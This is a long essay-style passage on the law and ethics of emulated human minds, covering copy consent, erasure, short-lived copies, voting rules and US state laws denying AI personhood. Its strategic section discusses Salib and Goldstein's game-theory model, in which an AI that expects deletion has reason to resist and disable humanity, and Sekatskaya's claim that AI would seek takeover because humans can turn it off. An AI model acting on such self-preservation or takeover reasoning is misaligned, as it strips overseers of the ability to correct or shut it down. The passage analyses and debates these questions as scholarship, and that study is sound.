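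Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, doubted that one country could restrict copying for long. If an emulation economy doubled every few weeks, as he thought possible, that country could soon be at the mercy of one without restrictions. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lose out. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

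### Copies nobody agreed to

A court that discovers a stolen copy of the lawyer can't remedy the theft by erasing her, because she is the victim. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. Erasing the copy would then be like killing the hostage. The law of stolen goods would suggest erasing her, since a court can order the destruction of pirated discs. This is a strong practical reason not to treat emulations as property, even where an owner controls copying.

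The stolen lawyer's own family might prefer to have her erased. Hanson thought that losing a single copy to pirates could lead to millions of tortured slaves, so emulations might want bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct when someone breaks in or sends a command. The lawyer may well have agreed to such a device. But if her family can trigger it, they have a selfish reason to erase her even if she would rather wait for rescue, because a stolen copy knows the family's secrets and competes for its work.

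Freeing unlawful copies can reward the people who made them. Suppose a political party copies a loyal supporter a million times in the week before an election. If the court frees all the copies and lets them vote, the party gets the votes it broke the law to obtain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies created this way. The copies could keep every other right, but a million innocent people would have less say than their neighbours. Running them at human speed would also cost $10 million a year, which the offender should pay but may not be able to afford.

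*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too anthropomorphic, as if they were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The criticism has some force on voting, since giving each mind one vote makes little sense once anyone can produce a million minds. It is much weaker on erasure, because an emulation has a human mind and presumably a human's reasons for wanting to live.

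### Saying yes in advance

An emulated person's veto over being copied could be inalienable in Ellerman's (2024) sense, meaning that she could never transfer it, and she could still consent to particular copies. Agreeing to ten copies for a job she knows is like signing ten contracts. Selling the veto would let the buyer decide about every later copy, including copies for jobs that don't exist yet.

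The holder of a scan can also exploit conditional consent. In EBSCO's summary of the novel, *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, a woman named Maria lets Durham have her copied after he promises not to activate the copy unless necessary. Durham's own copy later wakes hers. Maria's copy could not dispute whether this was necessary, because she was in storage when someone else decided.

The veto should therefore apply whenever someone starts a copy, not just when someone saves one. If consent to one of her frequent backups also counted as consent to run it, anyone with access to the archive could start as many people as they liked.

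The short story *Lena* (2021), by the writer known as qntm, imagines what happens when consent never expires. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo agreed to the scan, but courts decide that he has no right to control how others use it. People keep running it as a worker, and each copy starts with the same memories and doesn't know what happened to the earlier ones. A legislature could prevent this by making consent lapse after a fixed period, such as a year. Anyone who wanted to keep running the scan would then have to ask someone who knew how the previous year's copies had fared.

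### Pausing, storing and erasing

There are four ways to stop an emulation. Pausing halts the computation but leaves her on her machine, ready to resume. Storing moves her saved state to an archive and frees the machine for somebody else. Erasing deletes the running version but leaves older saves, so she loses everything since the last save. The fourth way is to erase every stored version as well, after which nobody can start her again.

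An emulated person would experience nothing during either a one-second pause or a century in storage. The difference matters mostly to other people, who have to pay for the archive, keep it readable and decide when to wake her. If nobody is required to wake her by a set date, storage can have the same effect as killing her. If the law let a firm store emulations but not erase them, the firm could store everyone who complained. The law could treat storage against her will as a kind of detention, with a release date that an outsider can enforce.

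Some emulations would choose storage. The copy in Egan's story runs seventeen times slower than ordinary people, so an afternoon with him would take a visitor about half a week. He considers having himself suspended until computers are faster. Storage also allows mistakes to be corrected. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving early AI systems that people had to restrict for safety, so that a later and safer society can compensate them.

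### The copy who changes her mind at four

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an emulation economy. An emulation would make them at the start of a working day, and they would end or retire when the day was over. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the copies' experience is lost. Shulman describes a more extreme version, in which a firm saves a worker's state when she is most alert, runs a new copy from that save for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

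Hanson thinks emulations would see such an ending not as death but as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Ronald Bailey's review in Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes him as saying that erasing an hours-old copy would usually seem "a rather small loss". Bailey doubts this, arguing that each copy would be a fully aware person. Resistance could therefore be a huge source of conflict, he says, although rebels with a few hours of computing time would struggle to organise it.

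Suppose the lawyer copies herself at nine in the morning. The copy will check leases until five and then end, while the lawyer goes to court. Both remember agreeing to this, but at four the copy says she would like to go on living.

Hanson's comparison with forgetting a drunken evening fits the lawyer well, since she will lack only the memory of a dull day, but it fits the copy less well. The person who drank too much is the same person who wakes up the next morning, whereas the lawyer who goes home at five spent the day somewhere else. Whether the copy in any sense survives as the lawyer depends on unsettled theories of identity.

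Philosophers disagree even about an easier case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which slightly more than a third of them accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer the view that the traveller dies. The case is easier because the duplicate remembers the whole journey to the machine, while the lawyer remembers nothing of her copy's day.

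The best argument for holding the copy to her promise is that she would not exist without it. If copies could choose to keep running, the lawyer might never have risked creating a rival for her clients. But courts usually award money for a broken contract, and it is hard to imagine one ordering a death. The money at stake is also small, since at $10 a year another day on the machine costs less than 3 cents.

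Small sums add up over a million copies a day, so the law might offer a cheaper option. Any copy who asked could retire at a thousandth of human speed, though retirement at that speed would be lonely. Running each retired copy would cost a cent a year, which 20 cents invested at 5% would cover indefinitely. A day's work at the earlier wage of $14 a year is worth about 4 cents, and eight hours of hardware cost about 1 cent, which leaves the firm about 3 cents per copy. Leaving aside storage, the firm could therefore afford the scheme if no more than about one copy in seven asked to retire. Competition would shrink that margin, and more copies might ask once they knew they could.

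The number of emulations that would ask to be ended may depend on how long they had been running. Egan's copy tries to end itself before getting dressed, because it fears that ordinary actions would make it take itself seriously. After a shower, breakfast and some sunshine, it no longer knows what it wants. Real emulations might behave differently, but firms could easily test the effect of running time by comparing refusals after one hour and after eight.

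A low refusal rate might show only which copy families had outcompeted the rest. Shulman expects families whose members accept deletion to win, because they would be more productive and could pay more for hardware. He compares such a member to a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies carried on her projects. Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional simulated tests that they can't tell from real life, so a copy who thought of refusing at four might suspect a loyalty test and keep quiet.

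Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, recommends using thought experiments to find where plausible intuitions lead to very different conclusions. Varying when the copy is deleted does this well. If someone deletes her one second after nine, almost everything in her mind survives in the lawyer's. If someone deletes her after ten years, when she has friends and a career of her own, nearly everyone would call it killing. People disagree mostly about deletion after hours or days, the period in which Hanson's short-lived copies would do their work.

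Even a near-unanimous intuition might be wrong. Kent points out that before anyone knew about DNA, a careful thinker could have concluded that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Geneticists then discovered a further fact that matters to many people and in many legal systems. He thinks a science of consciousness might similarly reveal a further fact about identity, perhaps that a person can have only one true successor.

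A legislature can't deduce from any of this how long a copy must run before ending her counts as death rather than forgetting. It could set a limit by convention, as it does with the voting age, and require firms to store any copy who objects to being ended. Storage would also protect evidence. If the copy changed her mind because she discovered that the firm was backdating leases, ending her on schedule would destroy the only witness.

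Short-lived copies would also create the opposite problem, because a copy who commits a fraud minutes before she is due to be ended has no reason to fear prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if members of a group are willing to sacrifice themselves, the law may have to penalise the group's goals or the people who created them. For the lawyer's copy, that would mean penalising whoever ordered her.

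### The right to end

An emulation who owns herself and hates her life can change jobs, move or slow down. If somebody else owns her, ending her own life may be her only way out, and even that may not work. In the novel, Durham's first four copies all chose to end themselves, and he restarted them hundreds of times. Copies are not legally human, and they have the option to end themselves only because technical software standards require it. When Durham sabotages that option, he breaks the rules without violating any right of the copy's. The fifth copy looks at a kitchen knife and realises that Durham would probably let him die and then run him again without the knife.

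An emulation's right to end its own run protects it very little if the owner keeps a save and may run it. The restarted emulation would not know that an earlier run had chosen to stop, or why. Egan's copy gains something by refusing to cooperate until Durham treats him as a colleague, and Durham agrees, though not very convincingly. An owner with a save from before the quarrel could skip the negotiation by running that save, much as the users of the scan in *Lena* can always start again with a worker who has no grievances yet.

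The right therefore has to cover the archive. But the older saves may not be the emulation's alone to erase. A save made at eight in the morning, before the lawyer copied herself, belongs to the lawyer's past as much as the copy's, and erasing it could destroy the lawyer's backup. A workable rule would let an emulation erase every save made since she separated from the others. Starting an older save would count as making a new copy, which the copy veto would cover. Without the veto, her owner could replace her the same day from the last shared save, losing only what she had learned since.

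Some emulations might end themselves in a panic. In Egan's novel, 15% of the copies who wake after old age or terminal illness decide, usually within hours, that they can't live this way. A waiting period might save some of them, but Durham's locked exit is in effect a waiting period with no end, and the person who controls it benefits from the delay. A fair waiting period would need a fixed length and someone other than the owner in charge.

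Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, in which earlier saved versions of a mind would judge later changes to it. An earlier version could help a court find out whether an owner had edited out the mind's wish to stop. But the court would have to wake that version to ask, and it might then want to stay awake.

The right also does not help someone who should use it but won't. The TV Tropes page on *Permutation City* describes another character, Thomas Riemann, who accidentally killed his former girlfriend and later becomes immortal without intending to. He punishes himself endlessly, and nobody can get him out. Only someone with the power to stop him could help, and owners would abuse that power. A court could perhaps hold it instead and use it only to pause him.

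### Whether lenders and investors may block it

A lender would want an emulation's right to end herself suspended until she had repaid her loan. If 1% of borrowers ended themselves each year and the lender recovered nothing, it would need to charge roughly 6% interest instead of 5%. On a debt of $40, that adds about 40 cents a year. An emulation who earns $14 could afford this, but one who earns $12 could not. Creditors who lend to humans already bear this risk, since they can claim against a dead borrower's estate but can't forbid her to die. A lender that could force an emulation to keep running until she repaid her founding debt would have one of the worst powers of an owner.

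Pausing is different because a debtor could avoid paying for ten years and then come back. The law could let interest build up during the pause and let the lender take the machine, as long as her saved state was kept safe.

Investors who paid $40 for half of her surplus would lose $2 a year if she stopped, but they could spread that risk over many emulations. They might also want to end her against her will if another emulation could use the same machine more profitably. It would be safest to give them no vote on whether she ends or continues.

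Investors could still ask to start a replacement from an old save. She might agree if she was just tired of living and bore them no ill will, but she would refuse if she thought nobody should have to live as she had. Her refusal would have to remain binding after she was gone, or the investors could wait and start the replacement then.

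## Strategic arguments for and against full autonomy

A copy veto or a right to end costs owners and lenders money, and a legislature that grants such rights out of sympathy may revoke them if that sympathy fades. Several writers therefore appeal to human self-interest, arguing that humans would be safer and richer living among free digital minds than owning them. Most objections concern what free minds could do once they can multiply and vote.

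### Integration and taxes on copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations should be integrated and not owned, because violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring countries. Many groups could seize power if their members acted together, he wrote, but short people don't kill all the tall ones because they know the killing might not stop there, and some of their best friends are tall. He also advised against sparing other people's feelings by banishing emulations to space or the seas.

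Integration works by giving emulations ties to humans. A free emulation who works as a contract lawyer and has a human spouse, human clients and a loan from a human pension fund has good reasons to help stop a revolt. But such ties would be hard to keep if she ran much faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, she would experience a friend's one-minute delay in answering as nearly seventeen hours. Emulations that fast would deal mostly with one another, and could become a separate class even if no one excluded them.

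Hanson expected voters to demand limits on copying. He thought a ban would only delay copying, because another country would allow it or people would do it in secret. Hardware would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first few people copied would have a bigger lead. He preferred a tax on copies, which would slow growth but still leave total wealth growing faster than without emulations. He gave no rate, but warned that an especially heavy tax could endanger the peace.

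In the earlier founding-debt example, free copying pushes the wage down to $12. A yearly tax of $1 per copy would stop the fall at $13, so employers would end up paying the tax and would hire fewer copies. Hanson's worry that the tax would take from poor emulations to pay richer humans applies mainly to copies already living on $12 when it starts, because their wage rises only after some of them leave the market. It also applies wherever cheap AI keeps the wage from rising.

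### Why both sides might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*), Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue against treating digital minds as property. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They consider AI that roughly matches human ability, pursues goals humans don't share, and is strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

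Today the company that makes an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it. If a replacement would serve the company better, the company has a strong incentive to delete the old system. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Because the state would back the owner, the AI also has a reason to disable humanity in general. Deletion therefore exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation, though only the company benefits from it.

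The table gives the payoffs in their model. The numbers are invented, and for this first step only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do. Attacking gets them a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans leave them alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs assume that the winner takes what the loser had, that attacking beats defending, and that war destroys wealth. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't deter them, because they already expect to be deleted.

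### Why protection from harm might fail

Under limited ownership, the law would forbid owners to delete an AI or change its goals but still let them take all its working time. In the model, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so both prefer this arrangement and there is peace.

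This arrangement fails if the payoffs change slightly. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to make exploiting it worthwhile, so no division of 3,999 gives both sides enough. Salib and Goldstein add that humans give something up by keeping such protections, so an AI will expect humans to drop them eventually and will attack before they do.

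Cuba's patronato counts partly against this pessimism, since officials there enforced rules that cost masters money, though only as slavery was ending.

Salib and Goldstein also think their approach would be politically easier because humans would gain from it, but surveys suggest otherwise. Americans surveyed by Lima and colleagues were more willing to protect robots from cruelty than to give them economic rights, so they preferred the approach that Salib and Goldstein expect to fail.

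### What trade adds

Private-law rights let the two sides trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. An enforceable contract protects whoever performs first from being cheated, and each side gets a payoff of 3 from every completed trade. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but it cannot enforce a promise never to start a war, because the court might not survive the war. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise somebody could seize what it earns. It needs the right to sue for harm as well, because otherwise customers could get its work by threatening it.

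A successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 and can keep earning. This raises the bottom-right cell of the table from 3,000 to more than 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking a partner who intends to trade. But if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

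Their count of 1,667 trades leaves out impatience. They say that including it would generally mean more trades are needed, but impatience also limits the total value of trade, however many trades there are. If each side values the next trade 0.1% less than the present one, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. On their figures, the two options break even at a discount rate of 0.06% per trade. For people who trade daily, that is about 20% a year, and most people could be that patient. An emulation running a thousand times faster lives through nearly three years between daily trades, so she would have to be extraordinarily patient or gain far more from each trade.

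Research on human conflicts gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those that found the opposite by about two to one.

Humans also need something to sell if they are to trade with AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might have it even if AI became better at every job. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though he takes twice as long. An AI short of chips might hire humans for the same reason, because humans don't run on chips. But an AI short of energy might prefer to let humans starve, because they use energy too.

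### How well the model fits emulations

An owner who could replace the emulated contract lawyer with a more docile copy has the same reason to erase her as a company has to delete an AI. But her goals are human and her conflict is with the firm that owns her, so once free she has no obvious reason to disable humanity. Ending ownership might therefore remove most of the conflict before any trade takes place, which makes the case for freedom stronger for emulations than for AI with alien goals. This advantage could fade if competition among copies favoured values that few humans share.

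The assumption about power fits emulations less well. An emulation on a sealed machine can't attack anyone, so in the model her owner has no selfish reason to free her, and her suffering doesn't affect the owner's payoff. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly criticize theories that weigh people's interests by their bargaining power. They write that such theories come close to "might makes right" and offer no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable.

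Humans would also gain little from trading with emulations if AI already did the same work for less, which seems likely given present costs. The argument from trade would then be a much stronger case for AI rights than for emulation rights.

The model has only two players. Salib and Goldstein defend this for AI by arguing that copies with identical goals who can coordinate act as one. A family of copies might act as one, but emulations of a million different people would not. Humans are divided too, since a firm that owns an emulated lawyer takes the profit while its neighbours share the danger. Hanson's policy aims to prevent two sides from forming, so a model that starts with two sides can't be used to test whether the policy would succeed.

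War between digital populations might also destroy less than the model assumes. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a country's people ruins its economy, but an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact takes over its production. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting and should prefer an equal split. If war destroyed only 1%, each side would expect 49.5%, and slight overconfidence on either side could start a war.

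### A peaceful loss of control

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a case for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which could prevent great injustice. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would raise the danger only if they let a moderately strong AI grow so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would bar AI from improving itself without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence.

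Even if peace holds, its terms can change. If war still destroys 20% of resources, as in the same example, but the emulations have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect to get 72% of the original total by fighting. Humans can then keep the peace only by accepting 28% or less.

Full autonomy would also give emulations the vote. In *Ideas wanted*, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford asked readers of the online forum Less Wrong how much of democracy could or should survive in a world of copies. Suppose a city has a million human voters and admits one emulation, whose copies double in number every month. After twenty months, the copies would outnumber the humans without anyone having broken a law. At $40 each, they would cost about $42 million to create.

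Shulman and Bostrom note that emulations would control public spending and property law if they were a majority of voters. This threatens Hanson's plan for humans to live on shares in firms that lend to emulations. If most voters are emulations in debt, they can vote to cancel the loans.

Even if emulations never voted, their numbers could make welfare payments too small for humans to live on. A city that spends $10 billion a year on a basic income can give a million people $10,000 each. If enough emulations join to bring the total to a billion recipients, each gets $10. On the earlier figures, that runs an emulation for a year, but it won't keep a human alive for long. Officials could instead spend the money where each dollar provides the most life, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that officials would then pay for a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human.

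Any settlement between humans and emulations would be harder to keep because emulations could run much faster than humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations remain as frequent as usual, but in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If emulations ran a thousand times faster, a human's fifty-year retirement would span 50,000 years of their politics.

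### Votes, quotas and economic rights

Shulman and Bostrom accept that very unusual digital minds might deserve different treatment from humans, but say this reasoning does not apply to emulations. They suggest asking what rules humans would accept if they had the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, governments would probably require parents to post a bond or would limit permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. The table compares these ideas with two others.

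| Remedy | Elections | Public support | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per copy family | Copying wins no extra votes | Claims still grow | The branch that copies fastest can control the family's vote |
| Creator splits own vote with each copy | Copying wins no extra votes | Claims still grow | Later copies hold tiny fractions |
| Bond for each copy | Extra votes cost more | The bond pays for upkeep | A rich party can still buy votes |
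| Quota on copies | Limits extra votes | Limits claims | Other countries may copy freely |
| Economic rights without votes | Emulations have no say | Human voters decide | Human voters can change the terms |

Splitting a vote between a person and her copies is fairer than giving them a single family vote. If a lawyer gives half her vote to a copy, and that copy makes nine more and shares its half equally among all ten, each of the ten holds a twentieth of a vote. The lawyer still has her half, so the copies can't outvote her by multiplying.

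Both voting rules would still leave emulations almost powerless. If a thousand originals each had a million copies, a billion emulations would share a thousand votes, while a million humans would have a million. Copies of the same original who had lived apart for thirty years would have good reason to resent this. A legislature could let each copy's share of the vote grow with the calendar years since she separated from the others. This would stop anyone from making copies to win the next election, but it would only postpone the shift in power to emulations.

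Salib and Goldstein don't strongly predict whether giving AIs the vote would improve safety. They note that immigrants and foreign companies often own property and make contracts in countries where they can't vote, and that governments seldom tax them into ruin because that would destroy a valuable trade. But most immigrants are citizens of another country, while an emulation created in the city may have no other government to turn to. If she earns $12 and owes $2 in interest, even a small tax puts her in arrears.

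Their package also falls well short of full autonomy. They think rights to reproduce, self-improve and keep comprehensive privacy would each make AI more dangerous. They add that withholding these rights might not wrong an AI that doesn't care about them, but withholding some of them from humans would obviously be wrong. Emulations would presumably care about privacy as much as humans do, so a legislature would need a better justification for denying it to them. Limits on copying are easier to defend because humans would accept such limits for themselves.

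Another approach, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest, is to make sure that a large majority of the digital minds created would uphold protections for humans. With emulations, this would mean choosing whom to copy by their politics, which amounts to packing an election in favour of humans.

### Owning one's own hardware

In the philosophy paper *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that advanced AI would have a motive to take over mainly because humans can turn it off. Sekatskaya would remove that motive by making deletion a crime and letting an AI own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the computing resources it needs to exist. This ownership would be inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity. Sekatskaya would also judge AI by its conduct and leave its thoughts private, whereas Salib and Goldstein want humans to be able to estimate how strong it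 is.

An emulation's saved state is the equivalent of an AI's weights. If she owned both her saved state and the machine she runs on, nobody could lawfully pause her, sell her or start another copy of her without her consent, though she would still have to pay for electricity.

Taken literally, the rule would also stop her from selling an old machine to buy a faster one. It could make it a crime to end a short-lived copy on schedule, even if she had agreed to it. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count agents that can be copied. If every copy must own the computing resources she needs, nobody could lawfully start one without giving her a machine, so the rule would also limit copying.

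It would also change founding debt. A lender could claim the copy's wages but not her machine. This would work much like a bankruptcy law that protected her hardware, except that she could not waive the protection for a cheaper loan. Friedman's case for selling investors a share of future earnings is weaker when lenders can seize the machine. If lenders could not, it would apply to her as fully as to a student.

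## How present law would classify an emulated mind

No country has passed a rule like Sekatskaya's. If the emulated contract lawyer asked for her freedom today, a judge would have to rely on statutes and precedents that nobody wrote with her in mind. The wording of the statutes is known, but no court has heard such a case, so how a judge would apply them to her is a prediction.

Suppose an American firm scanned the lawyer after her death and runs one emulation of her on its own machine. The emulation gets a message to a friend, who petitions for habeas corpus, a procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. A friend can usually file the petition, and the prisoner needs no money or contract. But the procedure protects only persons, so the judge would first have to decide whether the emulation is one.

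### Whether she is a person

Animal rights lawyers have already tried this route. The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and lost in New York's highest court in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), American courts have consistently rejected personhood for animals, citing dictionaries, history, and the human-centred intentions of those who wrote the constitutions and statutes. The emulated lawyer's case is stronger than Happy's because she remembers a human life and can argue for herself. The firm would answer that the drafters meant living human bodies.

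Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that legal systems recognise natural persons simply because they are human. Statutes often add birth as a criterion. In US federal law, for example, "person" includes every member of the species Homo sapiens who is born alive. The word "includes" means that the definition could cover others, but it provides no specific basis for treating an emulation as a person.

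An emulated woman could claim to be the woman who was born decades ago, but that woman has a death certificate. Most American states count someone as dead after the irreversible loss of all brain function, or of breathing and circulation. She might argue that the loss was reversible, since her brain's functions have resumed on a computer. A judge would probably reply that the statute refers to the biological brain, which has been cut into slices. A court may let a death ruling stand even when the person is plainly alive. In 2013 an Ohio judge refused to cancel a ruling that Donald Miller was dead, although Miller was in the courtroom, because the three-year limit for changing it had passed.

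In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) suggests treating an emulation as a person whose whole brain is a prosthesis, since someone with an artificial arm, or with artificial parts in her brain, is still the same human being in law. This argument would work well for a patient who stayed awake while surgeons replaced her brain bit by bit. It is weaker for someone who died before being emulated, because a prosthesis normally goes into a living patient.

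She could also claim to be a new person. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution grants citizenship to people born or naturalised in the country, but guarantees due process to "any person". Courts have read that phrase to cover companies for some purposes, so it does not require a birth, but no court has applied it to software.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) describes a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg that reserves natural personhood for biological humans who have been born alive. Other beings can be juridical persons, the category that includes companies, if they can suffer or if granting them that status benefits society. An emulation who can suffer would qualify, but the law could limit the emulation's rights wherever they conflicted with those of natural persons. Berg's theory is a scholarly proposal that judges don't have to follow.

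### State laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have tried to settle the matter in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with laws or bills denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. At least four states have enacted laws on personhood. None of these laws mentions emulations, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

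| State | What the law does | Words closest to an emulation | Would it catch her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho (2022) | Forbids granting personhood | "Artificial intelligence", "inanimate objects" | Probably |
| North Dakota (2023) | Defines "person" for the state code | "Artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | Probably, where the code says "person" |
| Utah (2024) | Forbids courts and other public bodies to grant or recognise personhood | "Artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | Probably, with the least room for argument |
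| Tennessee (2026) | Defines "person" for the state code | "A software program", "any type of machine" | Almost certainly, where the code says "person" |

Neither the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) nor the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines artificial intelligence. Counsel for an emulated lawyer could argue that her intelligence is natural and only the hardware is artificial. They could also borrow the definition in a 2020 federal statute, which describes AI as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans. They could argue that she falls outside this definition because her objectives came from the emulated brain and nobody set them.

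A judge who considered the legislators' intent would probably reject both arguments. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, told a committee that it identifies personhood as a human being, "and that's it". Kalantry interviewed him and concluded that the sponsors in Utah and Idaho use genetics as their test. An emulation has no DNA, although the person she was copied from did. But the sponsors were thinking about rivers, elephants and robots, and they drafted quickly. Liebman notes that the first version of Idaho's bill denied personhood to "animals", a word that covers humans, and that its sponsor had to replace it within days.

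Under Idaho law, AI "shall not be granted personhood". The emulation could reply that she has been a person since birth and is asking the court to acknowledge her personhood, not grant it. The Utah Code blocks this reply because it also forbids public bodies, including courts, to "recognize" personhood.

The North Dakota and Tennessee laws work differently. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed a ban on granting personhood from *House Bill No. 1361* and left only a definition for interpreting other statutes. The definition doesn't control rights that come from a constitution or from judge-made law.

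Tennessee's wording is the broadest. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and machines. The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person", which FastDemocracy's summary does not mention. Either version would probably defeat an emulated mind's petition under Tennessee's habeas statute, which protects "any person" held against their will, and leave it to rely on the constitution instead.

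She would struggle to find sponsors in other states' legislatures, because the trend is toward denying AI personhood. The Oklahoma House passed a bill against it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026), which shows no Senate action after 21 April. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law that would also stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* would deny personhood to nearly everything on Utah's list, from atmospheric gases to weather.

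The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. Its main argument, as Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, is that a legislature may change the law but may not dictate judges' conclusions. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and that the dispute was political. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. If the plaintiffs win, an emulation in Utah could at least get a judge to consider her claim.

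A state law cannot override the federal Constitution, so if a federal court found that the Constitution protects the emulation as a person, Utah's ban could not remove that protection. Without such a ruling, a Utah judge would have to send her back to the firm, even if the judge believed her entire story.

### Who would own her

Even if the emulation isn't a person, the firm may not own everything about her. Copyright protects original expression, and a faithful map of somebody's neurons is closer to a record of facts. The firm would have copyright in the software it wrote to run the map, but probably not in the map.

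The firm may not need copyright to control the emulation, because it owns the disks and the processor and can keep others out. A friend of the emulated person who broke into the system to move the emulation elsewhere could be prosecuted under computer crime laws.

Copyright could cause the firm more trouble over what she writes. American law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an AI does not qualify. To stop competitors from copying her contract templates, the firm might therefore have to argue that a human wrote them, while telling the habeas judge that she is a thing. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, describe a Shenzhen court ruling that avoids this problem by giving the rights in an AI's stories to Tencent, which created the AI.

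The original's family might argue that the scan belongs to them because it came from her brain. The leading American case on tissue is against them. Doctors at the University of California removed John Moore's spleen in 1976 and used its cells to develop a patented cell line. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that he had no property claim to the cells, but could sue his doctor for hiding his research and financial interests. If the firm never told the lawyer that it planned to emulate her, her estate might have a similar claim. The estate would receive damages, but the emulation would not be freed.

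If the lawyer had paid for the scan herself and kept it in her own storage, it would probably pass under her will like her other files, and her nephew could inherit it. If she died in debt, her creditors might ask for it to be sold. Muzyka notes that if the law counts the emulation as the same person, nobody has died and there is nothing to inherit. The emulation would keep the house and the debts, so the nephew would have a financial reason to testify that it is only software.

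Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, has produced some law on preserved brains. American cryonics organisations generally take custody of bodies under the statutes for donating bodies to research. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court ordered a dead man's siblings to let the cryonics company Alcor dig up his body, because he had signed such a donation and they had buried him anyway. A firm with the lawyer's signed donation could probably defeat her family's objections in the same way. But the donation covers a body, and the statutes make no provision for a donor who comes back and objects.

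Muzyka also considers treating an emulation like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. A family might keep the emulation in something like an urn and switch her on for birthdays, which he thinks could drive anyone insane. Another problem is that relatives usually have the right to bury or cremate remains, so treating an emulation respectfully would mean ending her.

Brain-data laws could be just as dangerous to an emulation. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator. Deletion protected Girardi, but the same order applied to an emulation could mean its death, possibly at the request of the living person who had been scanned.

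California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of nervous-system activity, so it might include recordings from the lawyer's living brain but not the wiring map the firm made from dead tissue. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead. An emulation who counted as a living person could demand her own data under it, but she would first have to establish that she is one.

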